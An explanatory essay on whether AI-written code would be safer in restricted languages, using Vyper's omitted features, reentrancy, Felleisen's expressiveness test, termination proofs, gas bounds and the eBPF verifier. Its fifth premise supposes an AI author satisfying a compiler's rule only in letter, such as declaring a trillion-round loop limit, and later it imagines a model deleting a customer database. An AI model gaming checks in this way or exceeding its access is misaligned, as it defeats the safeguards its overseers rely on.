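# Restricting the language AI writes code in: what Vyper's omitted features suggest

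## Vyper and the case for restricting AI-written code

Vyper is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. Its designers left out several features that programmers expect from a modern language, including loops that can run without limit, inheritance between classes, and operator overloading, which lets a programmer give a sign such as "+" a new meaning. They accepted the inconvenience so that people could check Vyper programs more easily. A language that omits features for this reason is a restricted language.

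AI models now write much of the new code at some of the companies that develop them, and some programmers think these models should work in stricter languages. Vyper is a good test of this idea because its designers omitted features to make it stricter ten years ago, programmers have since trusted it with large sums of money, and its failures are on public record.

### Smart contracts and their faults

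A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. The ethereum.org guide *Introduction to smart contracts* defines a smart contract as a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, made up of code and data at a fixed address. Like a user's account, it has a balance in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, but no person operates it. Users send it transactions, the code runs as written, and nobody can reverse the result. The guide cites Nick Szabo's comparison of a smart contract to a vending machine, which takes money and a selection and dispenses a snack without a shop assistant. Anyone can publish a contract, and contracts can call one another.

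Programmers write contracts in a language that people can read, usually Solidity and sometimes Vyper. A compiler then translates the source code into bytecode, the instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM). The EVM is a simulated computer that every computer in the network runs. Because the same input always gives the same output, all the computers arrive at the same ledger.

Each instruction uses gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. Users pay for gas in ether, and every transaction has a gas limit. Without a limit, a single program that never stopped could hang the whole network. In an example from *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, a transaction has a limit of 50,000 gas. A basic charge uses 21,000 before any code runs, and storing one new value uses another 22,100. According to *Gas and fees*, if a transaction runs out of gas, the EVM undoes all its changes, but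 the user still pays. Solidity's *Security Considerations* warns that a loop whose length depends on stored data may eventually need more gas than the network allows in one block, which can stall the contract.

Developers can patch a bug in most software, but nobody can normally change a smart contract's code after its release, and victims rarely recover what a thief takes. *Smart contract security*, another ethereum.org guide, puts the total lost to such defects at "easily over $1 billion". That is a loose lower bound, since the same guide values one theft alone, the 3.6 million ETH that an attacker took from an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, at more than $1 billion. Another defect froze over $300 million in ether inside the wallet contracts of a company called Parity, where it remains. Developers can keep a contract's data apart from its logic, so that they can swap the logic later,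 or build in an emergency stop. They must plan for both before release, and an upgrade that needs several parties' approval gives an attacker more time to act. Attackers can also study their target, because every contract runs in public and its source code is often public too.

So the checking has to happen before release. The most thorough form is the audit, an examination of the code by outside specialists. *Vyper Preliminary Security Review* (2019), by the auditing firm Consensys Diligence, describes an audit as typically a last step before a production release, in which the auditors try to be exhaustive. But *Smart contract security* tells developers to treat an audit as one more round of review and to expect some bugs to survive it.

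Reentrancy is one of the faults auditors look for. It occurs when a contract calls a second contract, and the second calls back into the first before the first has finished its work. A payment is enough to set this off, because ether that arrives at a contract can trigger that contract's own code. Suppose that a contract keeps deposits for many customers and lets them take their money out like this:

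```
withdraw():
    amount = balances[caller]
    send amount to caller
    balances[caller] = 0
```

An attacker writes a contract that deposits 1 ETH and then calls the function. The victim contract reads the attacker's recorded balance, 1 ETH, and sends that amount. Receiving the money triggers the attacker's code, which calls the function again. The victim's first run is still waiting at its second line, so the recorded balance is still 1 ETH, and the victim sends another. The attacker's code keeps calling until the gas runs low, then stops, because running out completely could make the EVM undo the theft. The waiting runs then resume, and each sets the balance to zero. After ten rounds the attacker has 10 ETH, 9 of which came from other customers' deposits.

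Swapping the last two lines fixes the problem, because a second call then finds a balance of zero. Alternatively, the contract can set a lock that rejects any new call while an earlier one is still running. Both fixes are easy, and programmers have known about the problem at least since The DAO lost its money this way. But the mistake is easy to miss, because each line is reasonable by itself and only the order is wrong. It can also span more than one function or contract, as OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026) explains, so a reviewer who studies any one of them finds nothing wrong. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, gives the example of the trading platform GMX, which lost $42 million to a reentrancy attack in July 2025. GMX's developers had introduced the fault three years earlier in a patch that nobody audited.

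### How Vyper began

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, started work on Vyper in November 2016, five months after the theft from The DAO. The language was called Viper until the end of 2017. Blockworks' *From promise to niche* presents it as a simpler and more secure alternative to Solidity. But when Seberino (2017) interviewed him for *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin Discusses The New Viper Smart Contract Programming Language*, Buterin described it as a successor to Serpent, an earlier contract language. He said Serpent lacked a strong type system (rules that stop a program from confusing one kind of data with another), its compiler was hard to work on, and it made "unsafe and misleading code" easy to write.

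Buterin hoped to have Vyper ready for businesses within a few months, but it took much longer. The project soon had no dedicated maintainer, as the Ethereum Foundation (2020) recalled, and volunteers kept it going. Its best-known user became Curve, an exchange that suffered heavy losses in 2023 because of a fault in Vyper's compiler. Blockworks reports that contracts written in Vyper held 30% of the money in Ethereum-style decentralised finance in August 2020 and 2.2% at the start of 2024. This fall is weak evidence about the merits of Vyper's design, since it largely reflects what happened to Curve.

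Vyper's *Overview* states three principles: writing a secure contract should come naturally, the language and its compiler should be easy to understand, and code should be as readable as possible. On readability, it adds, "Simplicity for the reader matters more than convenience for the writer." An older version of the documentation goes further, saying it should be "maximally difficult to write misleading code" and that the developers cared most about readers with little experience of Vyper, or of programming in general.

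The rule of priority matters most here. An author writes a contract once. Auditors read it afterwards, and so may customers deciding whether to trust it with their savings, and none of them can correct it once it is live, so it makes sense to let the author struggle a little. The developers acknowledge the drawback, and in Vyper's *Frequently Asked Questions* they tell anyone who needs the missing constructs to use Solidity.

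### AI models as authors

Buterin designed Vyper for human authors. In April 2026, Google announced in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. The share rose faster at Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

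These figures measure the volume of code, not how many faults it has or how much of it was worth writing. But they are relevant to Vyper's rule of priority. A restricted language mainly inconveniences the author, who has to do without familiar tools. If the author is a model that can produce code at this rate, that inconvenience may matter much less than it did, while anyone who still means to read the code has far more to get through.

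In March 2026, the programmer Mark Seemann argued for stricter languages in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, an essay on ploeh blog. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI model that writes code.) He was responding to a suggestion circulating at the time that if people no longer read code, models might as well write machine code directly. Seemann replies that programming languages provide more than readability. They can also let the same program run on different machines and make programs easier for other software to analyse.

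Seemann emphasizes analysis most, particularly static type systems, which check a program before it runs. Tools that only flag suspicious code raise false alarms, which someone who understands the code must dismiss. A type system doesn't need such a person, because a program that fails the check does not compile. Seemann would not put an important system on the internet if a model had written it in C, a language in which programmers easily mishandle memory and create security holes. Tests might convince you that the system works, but it is much harder to convince you that a black box is secure. A language with fewer opportunities for insecure code deserves more trust, whoever writes the code, so a language for AI should have as many guardrails as possible, including ones that people would find annoying.

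The essay is based on experience with human programming and reports no tests of AI models. Seemann also concedes that models will probably end up writing JavaScript or Python, and that no language protects against misunderstanding what the customer wanted.

Others had made similar arguments. Willison (2025) reported Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would bring formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, into ordinary use. Kleppmann's reasoning was partly that models make it easier to work in the notoriously difficult languages built for such proofs. Szymon Teżewski, who publishes as jasisz, stripped down a language for AI models to write in, following a principle of "design by inconvenience" that Seemann quotes with approval.

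Vyper's designers wanted to help human readers, mostly by removing constructs, whereas Seemann wants more checks that a compiler can perform, even if no human ever looks at the code. In both approaches, the compiler rejects programs that a more permissive language would accept, and the code's author bears the inconvenience.

### The argument in five premises

The claim to examine is that AI-written code would do less harm if models wrote it in a restricted language. "Author" means the person or AI model that writes the code, and "reviewer" means the person or model that checks it before use. The claim depends on five premises.

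1. Leaving out constructs makes some faults impossible and others easier to see. Vyper requires a maximum length for every loop, so no Vyper contract can contain a loop that runs forever. A "+" in Vyper always adds, so a reviewer who meets one does not have to search the rest of the program for a hidden second meaning.

2. Those faults make up a large share of the harm. The premise concerns losses, and a simple count of faults could mislead. A language might rule out nine mistakes in ten and save very little money, if the tenth is the one that empties the account.

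3. Useful programs can still be written in the language, and models can write them. People who find Vyper too narrow can go to Solidity, but a rule that confined models to one language would close that exit. Models also learn from existing code, and small languages have little of it. Teżewski considers this worry and answers that, on some benchmarks, models do better in Elixir, a less common language, than in the popular ones.

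4. Someone or something checks what the restriction does not cover. A withdrawal function that pays the wrong customer can obey every rule of its language. To catch it, a reviewer needs a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, and has to compare the code with it.

5. The author keeps to the purpose of the restriction as well as its letter. The rule about loops exists to keep running costs within known limits. An author could satisfy the compiler by declaring a maximum of a trillion rounds, and the program would then have a limit that limits nothing. Vyper's developers promise in their *Overview* that programmers "cannot accidentally introduce dangerous patterns". That promise is about accidents, and the argument also has to hold for an author that treats the compiler's refusal as an obstacle to get around.

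## What Vyper leaves out

According to an early Vyper FAQ, the language leaves out modifiers, class inheritance, function overloading, operator overloading and inline assembly because they can make code misleading or hard to understand. It leaves out recursion and unbounded loops because nobody can put an upper limit on the gas such code will use.

### Constructs that mislead readers

A modifier in Solidity is a named piece of code that wraps around a function. The programmer puts its name in the function's heading, and the compiler places the function's body inside it. Programmers mostly use modifiers for checks, such as whether the caller owns the contract. But a modifier can also change the contract's stored data and run code after the body as well as before. The textbook *Mastering Ethereum* gives the example of `stageTimeConfirmation`, whose name suggests a check on the contract's age.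 Once the contract is ten days old, the modifier also moves it from `SafeStage` to `DangerStage`. A programmer who adds it to a new function may never notice this. According to Vyper's older documentation, a modifier "looks too innocuous" for something with so much power. In Vyper, the programmer writes the check in the function's body as an `assert` statement, which cancels the transaction if the condition is false.

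Vyper has no inheritance, which in Solidity lets a contract take the functions and stored variables of a parent contract and replace some of them. A Solidity contract can have several parents. If two of them have a function with the same name, a reader must know Solidity's precedence rules to tell which one runs, and may have to open several files to find it. The security firm Trail of Bits already knew this problem when it first audited Vyper contracts in 2019. Its *Watch Your Language* recounts that its auditors had seen so many tangled Solidity contracts that they built a tool to print the inheritance graph. A Vyper contract originally had to be in one file. It can now import code from other files, under rules stricter than those of inheritance.

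Solidity programmers often use the two constructs together. In the contract below, only the owner may withdraw the money, and the check is in a modifier inherited from another file. (The code that accepts deposits is missing from both versions.)

```
// Ownable.sol
abstract contract Ownable {
    address owner;

    constructor() {
        owner = msg.sender;
    }

    modifier onlyOwner() {
        require(msg.sender == owner, "Not owner");
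        _;
    }
}

// Vault.sol
import "./Ownable.sol";

contract Vault is Ownable {
    function withdraw() public onlyOwner {
        payable(msg.sender).transfer(address(this).balance);
    }
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the address that called the function, and the underscore marks where the function's body runs. A reviewer who opens `Vault.sol` sees `onlyOwner` and a line that sends the whole balance to the caller, but has to read `Ownable.sol` to know whether a stranger can empty the vault. If someone edits `Ownable.sol` so that the modifier also accepts a second address, every function that uses the modifier behaves differently, even though nobody has edited `Vault.sol`.

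The same contract in Vyper fits in one file:

```
owner: address

@deploy
def __init__():
    self.owner = msg.sender

@external
def withdraw():
    assert msg.sender == self.owner, "Not owner"
    send(msg.sender, self.balance)
```

The condition is now directly above the payment. But a contract with twelve owner-only functions needs the check twelve times, and the author could get any of the copies wrong. Neither compiler detects a missing check.

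Function overloading means giving several functions the same name and letting the compiler choose between them by their arguments. In the older documentation's example, `foo("hello")` records a greeting and `foo("hello", "world")` steals your funds. A reviewer who has read one `foo` may assume they know the other. Vyper requires a different name for each function. Optional arguments still resemble overloading, because the compiler gives outside callers a separate entry point for each number of arguments they might supply. But these entry points all run the same function body, which leaves much less room to deceive a reviewer.

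Operator overloading can mislead readers in the same way, because an author could redefine "+" so that it also sends money. A Vyper author who wants special behaviour must write a named function, so the reader at least knows there is something to look up.

Inline assembly is a passage of EVM instructions in the middle of ordinary source code. *Mastering Ethereum* gives this one:

```
3 0x80 mload add 0x80 mstore
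```

A line of assembly can add 3 to whatever number is at position 0x80 in memory. If the variable `fee` is stored there, the line raises the fee, but a reviewer who searches the file for `fee` will not find it. Assembly also bypasses the compiler's checks on types, memory and arithmetic. Solidity programmers often use it to save gas, which Trail of Bits thought was the compiler's job. Vyper programmers have to use built-in functions for low-level work, and a reviewer can search for each of these by name.

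### Constructs that hide the cost

A recursive function calls itself, either directly or through other functions. Each call may lead to another, and if the number of calls depends on the input, an attacker may be able to supply an input that needs more gas than the network allows. Vyper's compiler rejects recursion, so the author must write a loop with a fixed maximum instead. As Vyper's *Differences from Solidity* explains, the actual number of rounds can still vary below that maximum:

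```
for i: uint256 in range(count, bound=100):
    # pay customer number i
```

If `count` is 101, the EVM cancels the transaction. The author therefore has to think about the most work the contract will ever need to do at once. Lists and strings need maximum lengths too. For a collection with no such limit, the author can use a `HashMap`, which looks up one entry at a time by its key.

Vyper's ban on recursion covers only calls within a contract, but a contract can also make an external call to its own address. The June manual (Vyper, 2026) recommends this for developers who need one public function to call another. A function can also call itself this way, and then only the gas limit or a reentrancy lock will stop the recursion.

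### Three kinds of restriction

The FAQ's two groups of omitted features reflect the designers' reasons for leaving them out. Sorting the features by what an author loses is more useful for judging whether the same omissions would help with AI-written code. Comparing a full language with the smaller one that remains after a ban shows what is lost.

- The ban is a computational restriction if some program in the full language computes something that no program in the smaller language can compute.
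- It is a notational restriction if every program in the full language has an equivalent in the smaller one, with the same results and the same effects, so that only the way of writing it changes.
- It is an authority restriction if some program in the full language can read or change something outside itself, such as a file, a bank balance or another program, that no program in the smaller language can.

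The first two definitions depend on what it means for one language to be more expressive than another, a question computer scientists once handled loosely. In *On the expressive power of programming languages*, Felleisen (1991) pointed out that comparing what languages can compute is useless because most of them are universal, meaning they can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. He asked instead how much of a program you must rewrite when the language loses a construct.

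Some languages have a `repeat` loop, which does something and then tests whether to stop. Others have only a `while` loop, which tests first. Few programmers would miss `repeat`, because they can replace it on the spot:

```
repeat s until e     becomes     s; while not e do s
```

Nothing else in the program has to change. Felleisen made this idea exact. A construct is eliminable if there is a mechanical translation T from the full language to the smaller one that meets three conditions. T turns every valid program into a valid program. It leaves all the other constructs in place and translates only the parts inside them, so that for any construct F that both languages share,

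T(F(e₁, …, eₙ)) = F(T(e₁), …, T(eₙ)).

The translated program also halts exactly when the original does. If removing a construct forces the programmer to reorganise the whole program, the language with the construct is more expressive in Felleisen's sense, even if both languages can compute the same things.

Operator overloading passes this test easily. If an author has defined `+` for a type called Money with a function `add_money`, the translation replaces `a + b` with `add_money(a, b)` wherever `a` and `b` are Money. The compiler already has to identify those plus signs, so the translation can treat them as a separate construct and leave ordinary addition alone. The new program does the same work in the same order. Banning operator overloading therefore removes no computable function and restricts only notation. Function overloading also passes once each version has its own name, as do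 modifiers once the author has copied their code into the functions they wrap.

Unbounded loops fail the third condition. A program consisting of an empty `while true` loop never stops. In a language where every loop has a fixed maximum and no function can call itself, every program stops, so this one can't be translated. These limits also rule out useful programs. If the maximum is a number in the source code, the program can take only a limited number of steps, so it can't add up a list that needs more.

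Vyper's bans on unbounded loops and recursion restrict the set of computable functions only in combination. If Vyper banned only unbounded loops, an author could get the same effect with recursion, and if it banned only recursion, an author could use a loop and keep track of the unfinished calls by hand. On Ethereum, the restriction matters less in practice than in theory, because the gas limit would stop a long run anyway. Vyper's manual also shows how to process a long list over several transactions, handling a fixed number of items in each and saving progress in the contract's stored data.

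Felleisen's test also separates notational restrictions that are easy to work around from those that are hard. He did not discuss contracts, but the lack of inheritance looks hard to work around. The author has to merge the parents' code into the child, decide which version of each function to keep, and do the same for every other child. In 2019, auditors at Trail of Bits approved of most of Vyper's restrictions, but without inheritance they had to copy and paste whole contracts to make versions for testing, which they called error-prone. Vyper's developers have since built substitutes for inheritance, but not for operator overloading, which authors can work around one line at a time.

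The ban on inline assembly fits more than one kind of restriction. It is notational when it rules out an assembly passage that adds two numbers, because ordinary Vyper code can do the same thing. It is computational because assembly can loop without declaring a maximum, so programmers could use it to avoid Vyper's rule about loops. Assembly also gives direct access to the instructions with which a contract calls other contracts or creates new ones, and removing those would restrict authority. But Vyper's built-in functions give most of that access back under searchable names, so this part of the ban has little force. It makes more sense to sort the uses of a construct than the construct itself.

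### Calls and money

None of the seven omissions does much to limit a contract's authority. A Vyper contract can call any other contract on Ethereum, create new contracts and send away every coin it holds. The `withdraw` function above empties the vault in a single line, and few people would use a contract language that forbade payments.

Vyper makes external calls easier to see. Since version 0.4.0, released in June 2024, it has required programmers to write `extcall` before a call that may change something in another contract and `staticcall` before one that only reads. The EVM blocks any change to stored data during a `staticcall`, so that keyword limits the call's authority. `extcall` adds no limit, but it helps a reviewer find the points where another contract might call back in, as in a reentrancy attack. A reviewer also has to search for the built-in functions `send` and `raw_call`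 by name, because both can transfer ether without `extcall`.

Authors can also limit what their own functions do. A function labelled `@view` cannot change the contract's data, and a function without the label `@payable` cannot accept ether. The limit on ether is more dependable because it applies by default, whereas an author may forget `@view` or choose not to use it.

In 2019, Trail of Bits listed among Vyper's restrictions that one contract could not create another. That would have been a restriction on authority, but Vyper now has four built-in functions for creating contracts. The newest, `raw_create`, was added in May 2025 and accepts any bytecode.

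### The escape hatches

An escape hatch is a construct that lets the author switch off one of the language's own protections. Vyper has several.

| Construct | What the author can do with it | Protection it sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| `raw_call` | Send any data to any address | The check that a call matches a declared function |
| `raw_call` with `is_delegate_call=True` | Run another contract's code on this contract's own data | The guarantee that only code compiled with this contract can change its data |
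| `raw_create` | Release any bytecode as a new contract | Every check the compiler makes, since the bytecode need not come from Vyper |
| `unsafe_add`, `unsafe_sub`, `unsafe_mul`, `unsafe_div` | Calculate without checks | Cancellation when a result is out of range or the divisor is zero |
| `pow_mod256` | Raise a number to a power without checks | Cancellation when the result is too large |
| `skip_contract_check` | Call an address that may hold no code | The check that a contract exists there |
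| `@reentrant` | Exempt one function from a file-wide lock | Protection against reentrancy |

The delegate call is the most powerful of these. Normally, when one contract calls another, each works on its own data. In a delegate call, the other contract's code works on the caller's data. Developers use this to make upgradeable contracts, or to create many cheap copies of one contract. But the called code may be written in Solidity and contain assembly, modifiers and unbounded loops. A reviewer could therefore read every line of a Vyper contract without seeing the code that determines who gets the money.

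Vyper has arithmetic functions that skip overflow checks, which authors use to save gas. An unsigned 8-bit number can't exceed 255, so ordinary addition of 255 and 255 cancels the transaction, while `unsafe_add(255, 255)` gives 254 because the count starts again from zero after 255. Solidity lets an author turn off the checks for a whole block of code. A Vyper author has to do it one operation at a time, and a search for `unsafe_` finds every such operation except `pow_mod256`.

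Protection against reentrancy has been optional in Vyper. Programmers had to label each function they wanted to lock `@nonreentrant`. Since May 2025, one line at the top of a file can lock all its public functions except those labeled `@reentrant`, and the developers plan to make this the default. The lock covers only one contract, so it can't stop an attacker who comes back in through a different contract in the same system.

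### What Vyper has added

Several of these escape hatches were added later. According to Vyper's *Release Notes*, the same release added unchecked arithmetic, `skip_contract_check` and variable-length lists. The largest addition was the 2024 module system, which lets authors reuse code from other files. *Mastering Ethereum* explains that keeping a contract in one file had made it easier to audit but became a bottleneck as projects grew.

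The developers had hesitated over this for years. charles-cooper (2021), in *VIP*, a proposal to the Vyper project, traced part of the difficulty to the fact that an imported file might alter the contract's stored data without the reader's knowledge. His first answer was to allow only modules that stored nothing. The system that Vyper eventually adopted lets a module store data, but the contract has to declare it. With a module that handles ownership, the vault looks like this:

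```
import ownable

initializes: ownable

@deploy
def __init__():
    ownable.__init__()

@external
def withdraw():
    ownable._check_owner()
    send(msg.sender, self.balance)
```

According to Vyper's *Modules*, `initializes` gives a module a place in the contract's storage, `uses` lets one module work with another's data, and `exports` makes a module's functions available to outside callers, who otherwise can't reach them. These rules limit what one part of a program can do to another, since a module's author must declare the connection before the module can touch another module's data.

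However, the reviewer must again open a second file to find out what `_check_owner` does. Unlike a modifier, it can't wrap around the payment, and its call appears as an ordinary line in the order in which it runs. But it can change the module's stored data, as `stageTimeConfirmation` did, unless its author labels it `@view`, and the manual's example omits that label.

Modules also became more like the inheritance they replaced. charles-cooper later used the AI tool Claude Code to draft a *VIP* on abstract methods. He wanted authors to publish nearly complete contracts with gaps for others to fill, so that people would stop copying whole programs. He rejected inheritance on the principle of "no spooky action at a distance", meaning that you should be able to understand a module by reading it. His draft required each finished contract to list at the top which code filled which gap.

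The version in Vyper's *Abstract Modules* has no such list. A token's `transfer` function can call `_before_transfer`, whose body is in another file, and that file can delegate to a third. The compiler allows only one module to supply the missing bodies and determines which code each call will run before the program starts, so there are no rules of precedence to learn. Still, someone who reads `transfer` alone can't tell what happens before the tokens move, which is close to the original objection to modifiers. The 2026 manual describes abstract methods, but as of August 2026 Vyper's release notes listed no version that included them.

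### Which danger each kind addresses

The three kinds of restriction address different dangers in AI-written code. A notational restriction protects against misreading, so it helps only if someone reads the code. If a company merges a model's code after another model checks it, a ban on modifiers helps only to the extent that modifiers confuse models too. Modifiers may confuse models less than they confuse people, because a model can open six files as easily as one.

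A computational restriction works even if nobody reads the code, because the compiler enforces it. It protects against programs that run for too long or cost too much, and makes it easier to prove properties of the programs it allows, but it doesn't stop a withdrawal function from paying the wrong customer.

An authority restriction limits the damage from faulty or malicious code, even if nobody understands the code. A model with access to a company's servers could delete the customer database with one short command that has no loops, modifiers or overloaded operators. A language that copied Vyper's omissions would allow that command.

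## What bounded loops make provable

Because Vyper limits every loop and forbids recursion, its compiler can guarantee that a contract's own code will stop. No compiler, however good, can do this for every program in an ordinary language, because the obstacle is mathematical.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it. Suppose someone had written `halts(program, input)`, which always gives the correct answer. Anyone could then write this:

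```
trouble(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `trouble` is run on its own text, it runs forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so nobody can write `halts`.

Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this to nearly everything else a reviewer might want to know. It covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One example is whether a program ever pays a thief called Mallory. A tool that could always answer that question could also solve the halting problem. You could take any program that makes no payments and add a payment to Mallory after its last line, and the new program would pay Mallory if and only if the original one stops.

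These theorems rule out a tool that is right about every program, but a tool can still be right about most of the programs people write. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) warned against drawing practical conclusions from such results too quickly. A tool can also reject every program it cannot prove harmless. A restricted language avoids the problem by leaving out the programs that cause it. Vyper has no endless loops, so nobody can write `trouble` in it.

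### Languages in which every program stops

Meyer and Ritchie studied a tiny language called LOOP, whose programs work on whole numbers. A LOOP program can copy a number, add one to it, set it to zero, or repeat a block of instructions. This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

In the LOOP language, a loop that runs X times still ends if X grows in every round, because the number of rounds is fixed at the value X has when the loop starts. Every LOOP program therefore halts. The language can still compute powers, prime numbers and almost any other arithmetic function that people use. It is less restrictive than Vyper, because the number of rounds can come from the input, whereas a Vyper author must put a maximum in the source code.

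Total functional programming applies the same idea to a more practical kind of language. Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) starts from the fact that a functional program is a set of equations, which people would like to handle like equations in algebra. In most languages they can't quite do this. Even e − e = 0 may fail, because if e is a calculation that never ends, e − e never ends either. Requiring every calculation to end is useful here mainly because the ordinary rules of algebra and induction then apply, which makes other things easier to prove.

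Turner allows recursion, but a function may call itself only on a part of what it received. For example, a function that receives a list can call itself on the list without its first item, and the list must eventually run out. Every built-in operation must also return a result, so Turner defines 0/0 as 0. That is a questionable choice for software that handles money, since a program that divides by zero by mistake will carry on with a wrong number instead of cancelling the transaction, as Vyper does.

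Turner estimated from his own experience that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already fit his rules, and that many others fit after some rewriting. He admitted that Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor was hard to express naturally. For any algorithm with a known maximum number of steps, he offered what he called a sledgehammer, which is to add a counter that starts at that maximum and goes down by one with each call.

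An operating system isn't supposed to stop. Turner handled such programs by separating finite data from "codata", such as an endless stream of requests. A program may process the stream forever, provided it always produces the next response in finite time. An interpreter for such a language still cannot be written in the language itself, although a compiler can. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, later softened this kind of limit by showing that a total language can describe any recursive program if the description leaves open how to run the recursive calls. For most everyday code, then, the main drawback of guaranteed termination seems to be some inconvenience for the author.

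### Working out the cost

A static bound is an upper limit on a program's running cost that someone works out before the program runs. In a language like Vyper, four rules are enough for a contract's own code:

- Two steps in a row cost the sum of their costs.
- An `if` costs at most its test plus its dearer branch.
- A loop of at most N rounds costs at most N times its dearest round, plus the overhead of counting.
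- A call costs as much as the function it runs, plus a small charge for the call itself.

The last rule depends on the ban on recursion. If a function could call itself, directly or through other functions, you would need to know its cost before you could calculate it. Because Vyper rules this out, you can start with the functions that call nothing, then calculate the cost of each other function once you know the costs of the functions it calls.

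Take a loop that writes to as many as 100 storage slots:

```
scores: HashMap[uint256, uint256]

@internal
def fill(count: uint256):
    for i: uint256 in range(count, bound=100):
        self.scores[i] = 1
```

A round uses the most gas when it writes to a slot that has never held anything. That write uses 22,100 gas, including 2,100 for reaching the slot for the first time in a transaction. A hundred rounds therefore use at most 2.21 million gas, plus a little for counting and for finding each slot. If `count` is 3, the writes use at most 66,300 gas.

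The rules can overestimate gas use. If another function calls `fill(100)` twice, they give 4.42 million gas for the writes. But the second call writes the same values to the same slots, at 100 gas each, so the actual total is about 2.22 million. A more precise analysis could detect this case, but no analysis can detect every such case in LOOP. Meyer and Ritchie proved that once loops are nested three deep, no procedure can always tell whether a program runs faster than its loop nesting implies.

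A bound in gas also depends on Ethereum's prices, which are about to change. The proposal *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) will count each new slot as 64 bytes at 1,530 gas per byte, or 97,920 gas. A companion proposal, *EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025), adds 10,000 for the write and keeps the 2,100 for access. The same loop will then use up to 11 million gas. It will still stop after 100 rounds, but anyone who relied on the old figure will have to recalculate it.

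*Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) reports that the developers of the new prices replayed past transactions under them. Most transactions were unaffected, and some needed a higher gas limit. A few failed even with a much higher limit, typically because the contract's code set a fixed amount of gas. Concern about existing contracts delayed the upgrade in October. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has since scheduled the unchanged upgrade for another test network on 15 December, and the old prices still apply on the main network.

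### Bounds that do not help

A Vyper author can nest three loops of 1,000 rounds each. The compiler accepts this because each loop has a maximum, so the code would end after a billion rounds. Even at one gas per round, that is about 60 times Ethereum's limit for a single transaction, which is a little over 16 million gas. On an ordinary computer, at a millisecond per round, the code would run for eleven and a half days. Meyer and Ritchie made the same objection to their own theorem. Some LOOP programs, they wrote, "might just as well contain an infinite loop", because their bounds are so large that they would outlast the Milky Way on any input above two.

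Smaller maximums can cause trouble too. Raising the maximum in `fill` from 100 to 1,000 increases the bound to 22.1 million gas, which is more than any transaction can use. The function will work in tests with small counts but fail whenever it has to fill more than about 750 new slots, so someone still has to compare the bound with the transaction's gas limit.

Calls to other contracts are a more serious gap. Vyper's developers promise that every function call has a calculable upper bound, but an external call may run code written in another language with unbounded loops. The only certain bound is then the gas the caller passes on. By default, a contract can pass on up to 63/64 of its remaining gas. If it has 1,000,000 gas, the other contract can use 984,375 and leave 15,625, too little to fill one new storage slot. The caller's author can tighten the bound by passing on a smaller fixed amount,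 but that amount may stop being enough if operations later require more gas.

### Static bounds and runtime limits

Gas already stops runaway programs in Solidity, and a company can put a time limit on an AI model's Python code. Such limits work in any language, cover any other code the program calls, and require no proof. So what does a static bound add?

The main advantage of a static bound over a runtime limit is that it can show before release that a job will always finish within the limit. A runtime limit acts only once the program is running. The EVM undoes a contract's changes when the gas runs out, but ordinary computers seldom do this. If a time limit stops a script after it has sent 400 of 1,000 invoices, whoever restarts it has to work out which customers have already received one.

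Solidity loops can also be written with fixed maximums, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Vyper requires these maximums, so a reviewer doesn't have to check that the author included them. That may be worth more when a model writes a lot of code quickly. Outside Ethereum, the arithmetic is less exact because instructions have no fixed gas charge. A loop limited to 100 rounds could still wait an hour in each round for another computer to reply. For most AI-written code that someone can safely stop and restart, a time limit probably provides most of the benefit. A static bound matters more when interrupting the program would do damage or when nobody can interrupt it.

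### The eBPF verifier

Linux has a system of the second kind, called eBPF. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. A faulty program there could leak passwords or freeze the whole computer. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that the kernel runs these programs at full speed, without time-consuming checks along the way, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each one first.

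The verifier works on compiled bytecode, so the restriction applies whatever the source language, which is usually C. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first checks the program's structure, then simulates each instruction along every possible path, recording what each value could be. If a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It rejects a program that might never end, read memory it shouldn't, or take a lock without releasing it.

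Before Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected all loops, so programmers had the compiler write out each iteration as separate code. The verifier now accepts a loop if it can prove that the loop ends, which it does by working through the iterations. A loop of 100 iterations, each with 20 instructions and a few branches, uses several thousand of the one million steps allowed. This makes the eBPF rule stricter than Vyper's in one useful way, because the verifier would reject an ordinary loop of a billion iterations for exceeding the limit.

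But the verifier also rejects safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier and found that the original program was safe every time. The sample consists of known complaints, so it does not show how often this happens. In another case, developers had to split one program into seven. Splitting helps because the verifier examines each part separately, with a new budget.

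Models have difficulty with the verifier too. Its error message marks the point where checking stopped, which can be far from the mistake. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs on the first attempt. When a tool showed it where the program had lost the proof the verifier needed, it repaired 38, which still left nearly half of the programs unrepaired.

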